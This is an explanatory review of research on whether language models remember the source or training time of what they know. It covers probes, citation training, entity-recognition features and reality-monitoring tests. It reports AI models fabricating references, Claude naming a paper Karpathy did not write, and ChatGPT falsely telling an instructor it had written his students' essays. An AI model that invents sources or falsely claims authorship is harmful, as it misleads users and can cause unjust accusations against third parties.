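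Dai and colleagues also found evidence that training on a problem can change how a model performs on it without making the text of its solution more probable. They mixed 64 mathematics problems into training that rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 14% to 17%, while its accuracy on 64 problems left out of training fell from 13% to 9%. Membership tests based on the log-likelihood of the written solutions stayed at chance. The sample is small, and the gap in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

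Dai and colleagues had to train their probes on examples labelled as old or new, but ordinary next-token training gives a model no such labels. A chatbot's "yes" could therefore also be weaker evidence than any row of the table, if the signal exists but doesn't affect the answer.

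## Traces of when and where a language model learned something

A language model's weights may hold a trace of the order of its training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for one in models whose training order they had chosen.

### Six groups of invented names

The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and a database of famous historical people. They replaced each name with an invented alias, either a random string such as "sjdhf" or a phrase such as "prickly cyan mouse", so that the model could not connect it with anything it had already learned. They wrote simple questions and answers about each alias, such as when the person was born and what they did for a living. They divided the 16,000 aliases into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, with five passes through each, and never mentioned the training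 stage in the text.

After the sixth stage, they gave the model a kind of question it had not trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations over all the aliases from each stage, then subtracted the stage-six average from the stage-one average to get a direction in activation space. In four separate runs with different aliases, the six averages fell along this direction in the order of training.

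Choosing the direction from the first and last stages guarantees that those two end up apart, but not that the four stages between them fall in order. Those four would fall in order by chance at most about once in 24 tries. When the researchers used only two of the four runs to fix the direction, it also ordered the stages correctly in the other two. A direction based on stages five and six alone put the four earlier stages in order too. Directions based on neighbouring early stages, such as one and two, worked less well and swapped a few adjacent stages.

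### Reading the stage with a linear probe

Averages can line up neatly even when the individual aliases overlap so much that nobody could place a single one. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes to tell two stages apart. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the activations for one alias, then

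$$P(\text{later stage}\mid a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1a_1+\dots+w_na_n+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. It uses aliases whose stage the researchers know. Because the probe can only compute a weighted sum, its success means the activations contain the information in a fairly simple form.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Llama-3.2-1B has about two thousand activations at each point in a text, so a probe has about two thousand weights. A probe for two of the six stages had about 4,300 aliases to learn from, and could memorise the stage of many of them. The researchers therefore trained each probe on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the other 20%, which the language model was trained on but the probe was not. To do well on those, the probe has to use something that aliases from the same stage have in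 common.

The probes told the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy when the aliases were random strings, and about 80% when they were phrases. Stages closer together were harder to separate, and two recent stages were easier to separate than two early ones. Accuracy was at chance (50%) when the model had been trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, or had not been trained on them at all. The main result also held for three sizes of another model, Qwen2.5. The probes reached about 85% accuracy on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained with a lighter form of fine-tuning.

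### Recently learned or well learned

A signal can vary with time without recording it. Newspapers turn yellow with age, so someone who has seen a few dated ones can roughly order the rest. But an old paper kept for years in a dark drawer will look recent.

Several results suggest that the probes may mostly detect how strongly the model retained an alias. Repeating one of the earlier groups in a seventh stage moved that group to the recent end of the line. Giving one group 15 passes instead of five pushed it further toward the same end. Groups that the model had not yet studied lay at the opposite end, and a direction running from "never studied" to "studied" also put the stages in order. If the probes do detect retention, early groups would have weaker traces because those traces had longer to fade, as happened with the documents inserted into OLMo 2's training.

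One way to test this would be to train a model on one group for 30 passes and then on another for three. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not run this test, but they expect a large enough difference in passes to reverse the order of the groups along the line. If so, frequent training would look like recent training along this direction, much as Huppert and Piercy's patients confused how often they had seen something with how recently.

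The forum post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* proposes a specific form of this explanation. It reports that, in most of the later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a fitted weighted sum of the activations predicted fairly well what score the model had given to the token it had just read. If recently studied aliases are less surprising to the model, a probe could be detecting that. The post didn't test the idea on the fine-tuned models.

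Krasheninnikov and colleagues had tested related explanations by choosing the probe's training examples so that early and late aliases matched on particular measures. One test matched them on six measures of the size and spread of the activations, and another on seven measures that reflect the model's confidence about the next token. At all but two or three of the last ten tokens of the question, these probes did about as well as probes trained on an equal number of randomly chosen examples. Matching on how predictable the preceding tokens had been also made almost no difference at most positions, which counts against the forum post's explanation. Matching on how varied the model's continuations were lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions.

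So the probes probably make some use of the model's confidence, but no single measure accounts for most of their accuracy. A subtler kind of strength could still account for most of it, since the researchers never matched on all the measures at once and a short list of statistics can't capture everything about the activations.

Further training provides the best evidence against a simple measure of recency. The researchers mixed all six groups and trained the model on the mixture for 30 more passes, so it had seen every alias equally recently. The six averages moved closer together but stayed in their original order. Probes could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy for random strings and about 60% for phrases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with reading the direction as time since the last exposure. The average time of all exposures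 might fit better, but then accuracy should have kept falling as the mixed passes accumulated, and it levelled off after the first few. The researchers suggest that the old distinction survived because it did not interfere with predicting the text, so training did not push the model to remove it.

### Names and single sentences

In these experiments each alias appeared in only one stage, so the trace could be attached to the alias as a whole. To show whether a model has read a particular text, the trace would have to be more specific. The researchers therefore ran a two-stage version in which every alias appeared in both stages, but with different questions. For example, the model might learn an alias's date of birth in the first stage and its occupation in the second. The probe then had to tell in which stage the model had trained on a particular question about the alias.

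Accuracy was only about 60%, and it fell to chance after mixed training. As in the test with shuffled word pairs, familiarity was of little use, because every alias was equally familiar from both stages. This test is the study's closest to a human source test, and the model had retained very little of the information it needed.

The researchers also tested whether a model could report the stage in words. They took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of this extra training, so it can use the trace in its answers. However, they had to teach it to do this with thousands of correctly labelled examples, and they leave open whether any model could report such information without that training.

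Under the source monitoring framework, people's memories also carry no label for when or where they were formed. A person who judges that a memory is old because it is faint is using a cue that varies with time, and she may be wrong for the same reasons as a probe. The extra fine-tuning gave the model a rule for interpreting such a cue.

I would place what these models have somewhere between familiarity and source memory.

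The trace survives even when all the aliases are equally recent, which a plain measure of familiarity would not explain. But it is much stronger for names than for sentences, and at best it distinguishes one batch of thousands of aliases from another. It is still evidence against a strict version of the proposal that a network keeps no information about when it learned a text, because nothing in the text indicated the training stage.

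It is uncertain how far this applies to a chatbot's main training, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, on artificial data, in models with at most 8 billion weights. The direction was nearly the same in runs with different aliases, so they suspect that it existed before the fine-tuning. Main training might have produced it if documents on the same topic tended to appear close together, since favouring recent material would then improve predictions. They doubt this explanation because it requires the documents to be in a non-random order.

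A probe may also find a trace that plays no part in what a model accepts as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used probes to test whether models represent implanted false facts in the same way as genuine knowledge. The researchers had to check that the probes weren't just detecting the order of training, and they note that a model can represent implanted facts differently without disbelieving them. The models that accepted both an old cure and its replacement may likewise represent the two differently.

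### Ranking sources with CTRL

A training stage is a very coarse kind of source, but developers can give a model finer information by writing the source into the training text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion weights, which was large for its time. They began every training passage with a code for the collection it came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned $p(x\mid c)$, the probability of a text $x$ given a code $c$ for its source.

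Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of a source given a text:

$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c).$$

To estimate which source a text came from, one runs it through the model once with each source's code, multiplies each resulting probability by $p(c)$, the probability of that source before seeing the text, and ranks the results. Suppose the tokens of a ten-token sentence have a typical probability of 0.20 with the code for a legal forum and 0.18 with the code for a cookery forum. The whole sentence is then about 2.9 times as probable with the legal code. If the two sources were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the sentence came from the legal forum is 74%. If the cookery forum had supplied ten times as much text and $p(c)$ reflected this, that probability would be only 22%. Keskar and colleagues found that basing $p(c)$ on the amount of text favoured large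 collections too heavily, so they treated all sources as equally likely.

For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the top source was a Reddit forum for legal advice. For the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it was Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. The rankings were also sensitive to punctuation. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie" dropped a conspiracy forum from its top three sources. Keskar and colleagues warn that the method measures how similar a text is to each collection, and that it often credits contradictory claims to the same source.

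The ranking would be much the same for a complaint about a landlord that somebody wrote this morning. The method has to choose among the collections in the training data and can't answer "none of these". It identifies the kind of place where such a text would appear, which helps in inferring a source but doesn't show that the model trained on the text. The researchers also calculated the ranking themselves from the model's probabilities.

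More recent work has used labels mainly to make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw the web address before each document did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality did not noticeably speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that topic labels did help, and that addresses scrambled into meaningless strings worked as well as readable ones, apparently because either kind indicates which documents belong together. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt without one.

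### Teaching a model to cite

None of these methods requires a model to name its source. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to do so and found that the result depended heavily on where they put each document's identifier. When they put it once, at the end, the model learned to produce it after reading the whole document. The model then cited poorly when given a question, because a question supplies only one fact.

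Putting the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model correctly answered questions about documents it had not practised citing, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. It could choose only among identifiers that existed in the training data, but with 100,000 documents, random guessing would almost never succeed. The parts of surnames in the identifiers might have given the model a hint, but it was still right 39.8% of the time with random eight-digit numbers instead, so most of its success didn't depend on such hints.

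Repeating each document with its sentences shuffled improved the citations. Copying a document's facts into other, randomly chosen documents led the model to answer more questions correctly but did not improve the citations. As in the Hopfield network, repetition strengthened memory for the source only when the source stayed the same.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried a similar approach with real documents, using titles as identifiers. They continued training the 7-billion-weight model Qwen-2.5 on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that it could not have seen before. In one version, they added the title to the end of each chunk of text. In another, they also trained the model on many generated questions and answers. Some questions were about the contents of a named document, and others had answers that cited supporting documents.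 The table shows the percentage of correct citations, with a model trained only to give citations as the baseline.

| Documents | Baseline | Titles added | Titles and practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| Web pages | 6% | 9% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Invented documents | 1% | 2% | 24% |

On scientific papers, all three versions scored about 66 out of 100 for answer quality, so a model can answer equally well with almost no memory for sources or with a moderate amount. A drawback of the practice was that it added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained.

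The baseline did fairly well on Wikipedia partly because an article's title usually names its subject, so a model can guess it from the question. Huang and colleagues checked whether guessing explained their results on the invented documents. For over 90% of the statements, at least one wrong title was closer in meaning to the statement than the right one. About 40% of the citations were still correct where titles were least helpful, compared with 56% where they were most helpful. Guessing therefore explains some of the success, but the model had also learned which document went with which fact.

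Huang and colleagues also found that a model can store a document's title but often fail to name it as the source of its own answer. They added titles to the invented documents. When shown a document's full text, the model named the right title 27% of the time, and more repetition raised this to 75%. When given only a question and its own answer, it named the right title 8% of the time, and more repetition lowered this to 6%. With practice questions, the figures were 95% for the full text and 54% for its own answers. Someone who asks a chatbot where it learned a fact is giving it the second, harder task.

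For comparison, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much stronger model without this training, after showing it three examples of answers with citations. Its answers about scientific papers scored 93 out of 100, but none of its citations for them were correct. On the Wikipedia questions, 23% of its citations were correct. The test was harder for GPT-4.1 because the researchers could not restrict its citations to titles in their collection.

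## Language models asked to name the paper behind a finding

None of GPT-4.1's citations for scientific papers counted as correct, but the researchers accepted only titles in a collection that the model could not see. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models a fairer task. It described 68 published studies and asked the models to name each one, accepting small variations in the title.

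The studies came from a benchmark that Lee and colleagues built from papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes the setting of a study and asks what effect one thing had on another. One question is about a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour during a regional recession. Many economists would recognise this as David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey. In the memory test, a model was given the setting, the cause and the outcome studied, but not the result or any bibliographic details, and it could not search the web. It had to name the title, at least one author and the journal.

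The twelve closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) got all three right for 22.7% of the papers on average, and the seven open models for 0.6%. Three Google models account for most of the closed average, and the other nine averaged about 10%. The table shows six of the 19 models. The last column gives their accuracy on the benchmark's main task, judging whether an effect was positive, negative, mixed or absent, for 947 economics questions.

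| Model | Title | An author | Journal | All three | Effect predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 87% | 78% | 78% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 72% | 63% | 47% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 59% | 43% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 25% | 19% | 7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 24% | 25% | 4% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 72% |

The last four models predicted effects about equally well, although Claude Opus 4.6 identified a quarter of the papers and Qwen3 8B identified none. Within each model, Lee and colleagues also found no consistent link between naming a paper and getting its result right. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 53 of the 68 papers and was about as accurate on the other 15. But with only 15 papers in one group, a real difference of ten or fifteen percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

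### Correct results without a source

When Qwen3 8B seems to know an economics finding but can't name the paper behind it, this may not be source amnesia, because the model could have worked out the finding and may never have seen the paper in training. Schacter and colleagues could use the term for patients who knew that Bob Hope's father was a fireman but not who had told them, because nobody could have worked out that fact and the patients had certainly heard it from one of the experimenters.

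A model can often work out the direction of an economic effect. For instance, higher prices usually reduce sales, whether or not anyone has published a study of the product. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions, and it got about 47% right. The language models did better, so they were doing more than associating words with results. Their advantage may come partly from memory and partly from reasoning.

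A test with newer papers offers only weak evidence about the balance between the two. It used a version of the task that also supplied the result of a related study. Closed models got 78% of the original questions right and 73% of those about papers issued after August 2025, which they were less likely to have trained on. Open models did about equally well on both. But copying the supplied result would have got 70% of the original questions right, and the two sets of questions differed in other ways. A model that answers correctly without having encountered the finding cannot have forgotten its source.

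The correct titles are equally hard to interpret. Economists who cite a study usually state its main result and give its authors, title and journal in the same document. A model could learn from a few such citations which paper reported a finding, without training on the paper itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 78% shows an impressive knowledge of the economics literature, but it is semantic memory, the kind a person could acquire from reading lists. The model wasn't asked which document it learned each finding from, and the test could not have established this.

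Failure to name the paper is also weak evidence. Lee and colleagues point out that a model may draw on a study's findings without being able to identify the study. Unlike the experiment with patients, their scoring counts "I don't know" and a wrong title as the same failure, so it gives no rate of confabulation.

A model that gets part of a reference right could be guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named an author of 54% of the papers but gave the title of only 22%. It may have retained part of the reference, or named a prominent economist who works on the subject. Guessing could identify the journal more often than most of the models did. If the 68 papers resembled the whole collection, someone who always named the most common journal in each field would be right about 42% of the time.

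### Invented references

Other studies have counted invented references separately. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. These models are now old, but the form of their errors is informative because the fabricated citations often combined real authors with titles that did not exist. A later study found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28–29% of those on less familiar psychiatric conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder.

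*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between inventing a reference, declining to give one, and naming a real paper with the wrong details. These failures need different explanations, because a model that declines has in some way registered that it lacks the answer, while one that misstates a real paper has retained part of the reference. Invented references can also end up in print. An earlier audit by the same researchers found that 18 of the 30 references in one paper on urinary surgery were fabricated.

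### Features for known and unknown names

Two studies of the internals of language models suggest why a model might invent a paper instead of declining to name one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined small models that newer ones have since replaced, mainly two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They looked for *features*, directions in the model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network rewrites the activations at each point in a text as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

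The researchers collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model for facts about each. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

$$s=f_{\text{known}}-f_{\text{unknown}},$$

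where each $f$ is the share of names on which the feature was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They scored features for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features worked for all four types of name. One feature responded to "12 Angry Men", and another responded to "20 Angry Men", which is not a film.

A feature that is merely correlated with knowledge might have no influence on what the model writes. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations $x$ directly while the model processed a question,

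$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They gave the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally declined some of them. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them, and when they removed that direction from the weights, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model slightly readier to answer. Without intervention, it declined a question about an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown, but with the known-name feature strengthened it made up an answer.

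The effects were weaker in the larger models, and the interventions were about twice the size of the activations. Interventions this strong show that the features can change whether a model answers, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features matter in an ordinary conversation.

### How a familiar name led to a wrong paper

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the same kind of mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, Claude apologised and declined to name a paper.

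Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to interactions among several groups of features. The chat format alone activates a group they labelled "can't answer", so Claude tends to decline by default. A person's name activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen that tendency. But if Claude knows something about the person, features for known people suppress both groups, and Claude answers.

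Batson's name did not activate the known-person features, and Claude declined. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though weakly compared with the basketball player Michael Jordan's, and this was apparently enough to stop Claude from declining. Claude seems to have had only some knowledge of Karpathy's field to go on, so it gave a plausible title.

The researchers tested this account by changing how active the features were. Claude declined to answer in the Karpathy conversation when they suppressed the known-person features strongly enough, and it invented a paper in the Batson conversation when they activated the same features.

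This is good evidence that recognising a name can lead Claude to invent an answer, but the account is incomplete. The researchers needed strong interventions, and some did not work as expected. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not stop Claude from answering a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers studied Claude through a more interpretable replacement model that only approximates it. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are among the successes.

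The GPT-4o results on psychiatric conditions loosely fit this account. A model might recognise the name of a less familiar disorder well enough to answer but know too little of the literature to answer correctly. Sparse training data could produce the same pattern without any such mechanism, and no one examined GPT-4o's internals.

### Familiarity with a person and memory of a paper

The Karpathy error resembles false fame and provoked confabulation. A name seems familiar, a question invites a particular kind of answer, and something plausible fills the gap. Later parts of Claude's network use the signal from the known-person features, which affects whether the model answers, while Norman and O'Reilly's simulated cortex had no equivalent.

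However, these features may not measure familiarity in the technical sense. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model could supply facts about it. A name that appeared thousands of times in the training data, but only in lists of competition entrants, might therefore count as unknown. So the features may track how many facts the model can supply about someone, which usually rises with exposure, rather than exposure itself.

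The missing information was also different. The people who misjudged Sebastian Weisdorf had forgotten reading his name, whereas Claude lacked a fact about who wrote what. Someone who has heard of Karpathy but cannot name any of his papers has not necessarily forgotten an event. The error is therefore closer to a wrong answer in a general knowledge quiz than to familiarity without recollection, although in both cases a partial signal leads to a judgement that needs more information.

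Both studies are also about names, and neither shows that a model has a comparable signal for a particular passage. In the training-order experiments, the trace was much weaker for single questions than for names.

### Papers a model can see and papers it remembers

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested how well six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer when a researcher asks whether anyone has already studied a question. In the main test the models could search arXiv. In a second test they could not search but received the same lists of papers with abstracts. Most of the results therefore concern papers in the context window and show little about what the weights retain.

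The main questions came from 40 newly accepted papers that appeared after the models' training. The searches excluded these papers, and peer review was evidence that the questions were new. Each model gave an ordinary answer and, in a separate session with the same papers, a yes-or-no judgement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It usually described existing work as having done most of what the researcher proposed. For the other five models, the gap between these two rates was 30 to 62 percentage points.

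Zyskind also tested what the models claimed about the papers they cited, using questions that published papers had answered but with one part, two parts, or the whole field changed. Three models claimed 138 times that a paper came close to answering a question when it differed in several important ways. When asked to check each paper separately, usually with its full text, the models rejected 120 of these claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims, so they weren't just being stricter. When Zyskind rebuilt Astra's answers from Astra's own separate judgements and checks, the share that plainly called the 40 new questions open rose from 8% to 95%.

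AI models did all the grading, and Astra decided which claims were wrong. Astra's answers were also part of the test, but for the new conference papers the other models still rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims. A more serious limitation is that no human expert checked a sample.

Marsh and his colleagues had found something similar in people, who copied fewer old ideas when told to watch for them. Both the people and the language models had the information but did not make full use of it in the ordinary task. The models, however, had it in the text they were given, so better checking would do little for a model that has to rely on its weights.

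Zyskind gave each model an open question and four papers, including the one closest to the question, then replaced that paper with one that only shared the topic and asked again. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. Hedging fell by 47 points when the model could not name the removed paper in a separate test without any papers to consult, but by only 14 points when it could. Some models apparently remembered the missing paper and still treated it as prior work.

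In that separate test, Astra named 26 of 40 papers and Claude Sonnet 5.5 named 28. Such knowledge is useful when a search misses a relevant paper, but it can also mislead. Zyskind asked the six models about 150 ideas from papers submitted to a machine learning conference for 2022 and 2023, and told them to answer as of the submission deadline. When the models had no papers or search, they named what looked like a later paper on the same idea 55% of the time. For the ideas that reviewers had graded most novel, they did so 72% of the time, and they described 58% of those ideas as already studied.

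A model may thus have met an idea in the finished paper and mistaken that paper for earlier work. A person could make the same error by reading a friend's manuscript, forgetting whose it was, and later telling the friend that the idea was already in print. The model's error would be the reverse of cryptomnesia, in which an old idea seems new. However, Zyskind's check sometimes flagged the wrong paper, and the models may have ignored the instruction about the date. The evidence shows only that the models were 16 points more likely to say an idea had been studied if they recognised it, after adjusting for reviewers' grades, the models' own stated probabilities and differences between models.

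### Completing passages that developers had removed

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a passage that a model recites exactly must have been in its training data. They trained models and searched for 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first 25 tokens. For a model with 1.6 billion weights, they found about 152,000. They then deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

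When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with any of the passages, the models could complete about 1%.

Liu and colleagues looked up a random selection of the surviving 40% of passages and found a near-copy of each one in the training data, for instance with different punctuation or a small change of wording. Many were useful texts that people repeat, such as famous quotations. Most of the passages that survived the strictest deletion were easy to predict, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no passage that a model seemed to have composed independently, and they report a strong overlap between the passages models complete and those in the training data.

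They then tried to make models recite text that the models had never seen intact. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each of three recent texts, including a newspaper article and a social media post. In one method they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, choosing different tokens each time. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the social media post exactly. A person could learn a poem in much the same way from many torn copies, each missing different words. Splitting a text into short pieces among random tokens mostly failed. Larger models generally succeeded more often.

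Someone who already had the text had to make these damaged copies artificially, so in practice an exact recitation is strong evidence that the text, or something very like it, was in the training data. It doesn't show which document the text came from. If a news agency's report appeared in fifty newspapers with small changes, a model trained on those versions could recite the version in a fifty-first newspaper that its developers had left out of the training data. Whether the model has "read" that newspaper's article depends on how much two copies can differ and still count as the same text.

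### Asking a model whether it has read a text

None of these experiments included the question "Have you read this text?" There doesn't seem to be any published measurement of how often chatbots wrongly answer "yes" to it, either for invented texts or for real ones they cannot have seen, although a study of another subject may include one.

The nearest figures come from Zyskind's yes-or-no judgements of whether anybody had studied a question. With search available, the six models wrongly said "yes" to 0% to 9% of a set of open questions, some about invented things, and to 0% to 22% of the questions from newly accepted papers. These rates are fairly low, but the models could consult the published literature they were judging, while a model asked about its own training has nothing comparable to consult.

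Models may also choose "unknown" too rarely. Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from their economics questions and added "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o, released in 2024, chose it for only 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions. However, guessing the usual direction of an effect is sensible, and a model might be more cautious when asked what was in its training data.

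A rate of false "yes" answers means little without the rate of correct ones. A chatbot that says "yes" to 85% of the texts it never trained on and 90% of the texts it did train on has a $d'$ of about 0.25. A chatbot that says "yes" to 10% of the new texts and 15% of the old ones has about the same $d'$, as does the best test that Banaei and colleagues found for a single document without a comparison model. The second chatbot says "yes" far less readily, but neither can tell old texts from new ones much better than a coin toss.

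Researchers could measure both rates with an open model whose training data is public. Invented texts alone would be too easy as lures, because a model might reject them just for having unfamiliar titles and authors, much as Claude did with Batson. A better lure would be a book that newspapers had reviewed widely but whose text was not in the training data. The model would know the title, plot and author, so it could recognize that it had not read the book only by whether it remembered the text itself.

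## A chatbot asked whether it had written students' essays

In May 2023 an animal science instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce copied his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered that it had, according to NBC DFW's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*. The Washington Post reported that he emailed the class on the day final grades were due, saying that everyone would get an "X", meaning incomplete, and that students caught this way had received a zero. Some of the students had celebrated their graduation that weekend.

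One senior showed the instructor the Google Docs timestamps on her essays as proof that she had written them. Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023) reported a claim by another student's partner that seniors were temporarily without their diplomas. Texas A&M University-Commerce replied that no student had failed the class or lost the right to graduate over the matter, though its spokesman told the Post that some diplomas were on hold until students finished a new assignment. The university also said that several students had cleared their names and that one had admitted using ChatGPT. The instructor later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

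### Why ChatGPT could not remember

If a student had used ChatGPT, the essay would have been in the context window of the student's conversation, not the instructor's. A chatbot's weights do not change while it answers, so writing the essay would have left nothing in the model that the instructor could retrieve by asking. The company may have kept a log of the student's conversation, and searching it could have settled the matter. But that log, like the developer's list of training files, is not part of the model.

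If the company had later trained a new model on that conversation, the essay might have left a faint trace in the weights. That trace would be of the text, which is the same whether the student wrote it and pasted it in or ChatGPT produced it.

The only occasion ChatGPT had access to was the conversation with the instructor, in which the essays came from him.

The remaining evidence is the essays themselves. A chatbot's prose tends to be fluent and conventional. An executive at Turnitin, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI writing, told the Post that its detector looks for sentences that are "too consistently average". But a student who writes plain, correct sentences on an assigned topic will also produce average prose. Specialists in educational technology told the newspaper that less practised writers, including people writing in a second language, are especially at risk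 of false accusation.

Even the detector OpenAI released in January 2023 wrongly labelled human writing as machine-written 9% of the time. If its errors were independent, a class of 30 honest students would have had a 94% chance of at least one false accusation. ChatGPT wasn't a detector, and its answers probably came from a learned habit or from the question, which suggested why the essays might look familiar. One student admitted using ChatGPT, so it may have been right about that student's essay, but a chatbot that claimed every essay would have been right about it too.

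### Supplied words and invented words

The instructor was asking the chatbot to do reality monitoring, which means judging whether one produced something oneself. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a standard human test of this ability for six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Llama 4, a much larger network that uses only some of its weights for each token.

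The researchers gave the models pairs of words. In some pairs the model had to copy the second word, and in others the second word was blank and the model had to invent one. Later the model had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied by the researchers) or "internal" (its own), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the question came straight after the pair, either in the same message or a few messages later. All six models identified their own words 100% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the blank was still in the text and a model that called every word its own would also score 100%. The smallest Gemma partly did this, recognising only 48% of the supplied words as supplied when the steps came in separate messages.

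Supplied words also caused trouble because models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying them. The smallest Gemma did this for 63% of supplied words when all the steps were in one message. If a model has replaced the supplied word with its own, "internal" is arguably the right answer, although the study counts it as wrong. Ranjan and colleagues estimated that when models did copy the word, they identified its source correctly at least 91% of the time.

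The second experiment put a delay between the pairs and the questions. A model first went through 10 or 20 pairs, half with a supplied second word and half with a blank. Then it saw the first word of each pair and had to say where the second had come from. The whole exchange was one conversation, so a person with a transcript could have scrolled up to the pair and checked for a blank.

In half of the runs, the models also received feedback on every answer. The table shows averages over all six models. Guessing would give 50% in the last column, which is the mean of the other two.

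| | Supplied words judged correctly | Own words judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| All runs | 66% | 48% | 57% |

Ranjan and colleagues call this a reversal, because models had identified their own words better in the first experiment and now identified supplied words better. They connect it to the source monitoring framework, which holds that memories of external things include more detail about their setting. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that the models mostly answered "external". Without feedback they gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. One version of Gemma gave it for all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. By the researchers' analysis, most models had a $d'$ near zero without feedback, so they could hardly tell the two sources apart.

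Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a $d'$ of 2.01 with 10 pairs and 1.62 with 20 pairs. A perfect run with 10 pairs would have scored about 2.77 under the study's correction for small samples. The conversation therefore contained what a model needed to solve the task.

The size of the context window could explain some of the failures. The researchers ran the models with a program called Ollama and left the window at its default size. According to Ollama, the default is 4,096 tokens, although its *Context length* gives defaults of up to 256,000 for machines with enough graphics memory. If the window was small, the longest conversations may have been too long for it, and the models would have been guessing about pairs they could no longer see. This probably wasn't the main problem, since doubling the number of pairs lowered accuracy only slightly.

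### What feedback did to accuracy and confidence

The average stayed at 57% after feedback, but the models called fewer words "external", whether the words were their own or supplied to them. They therefore made fewer errors on their own words and more on the supplied ones. This pattern is consistent with a shift in criterion and no change in sensitivity.

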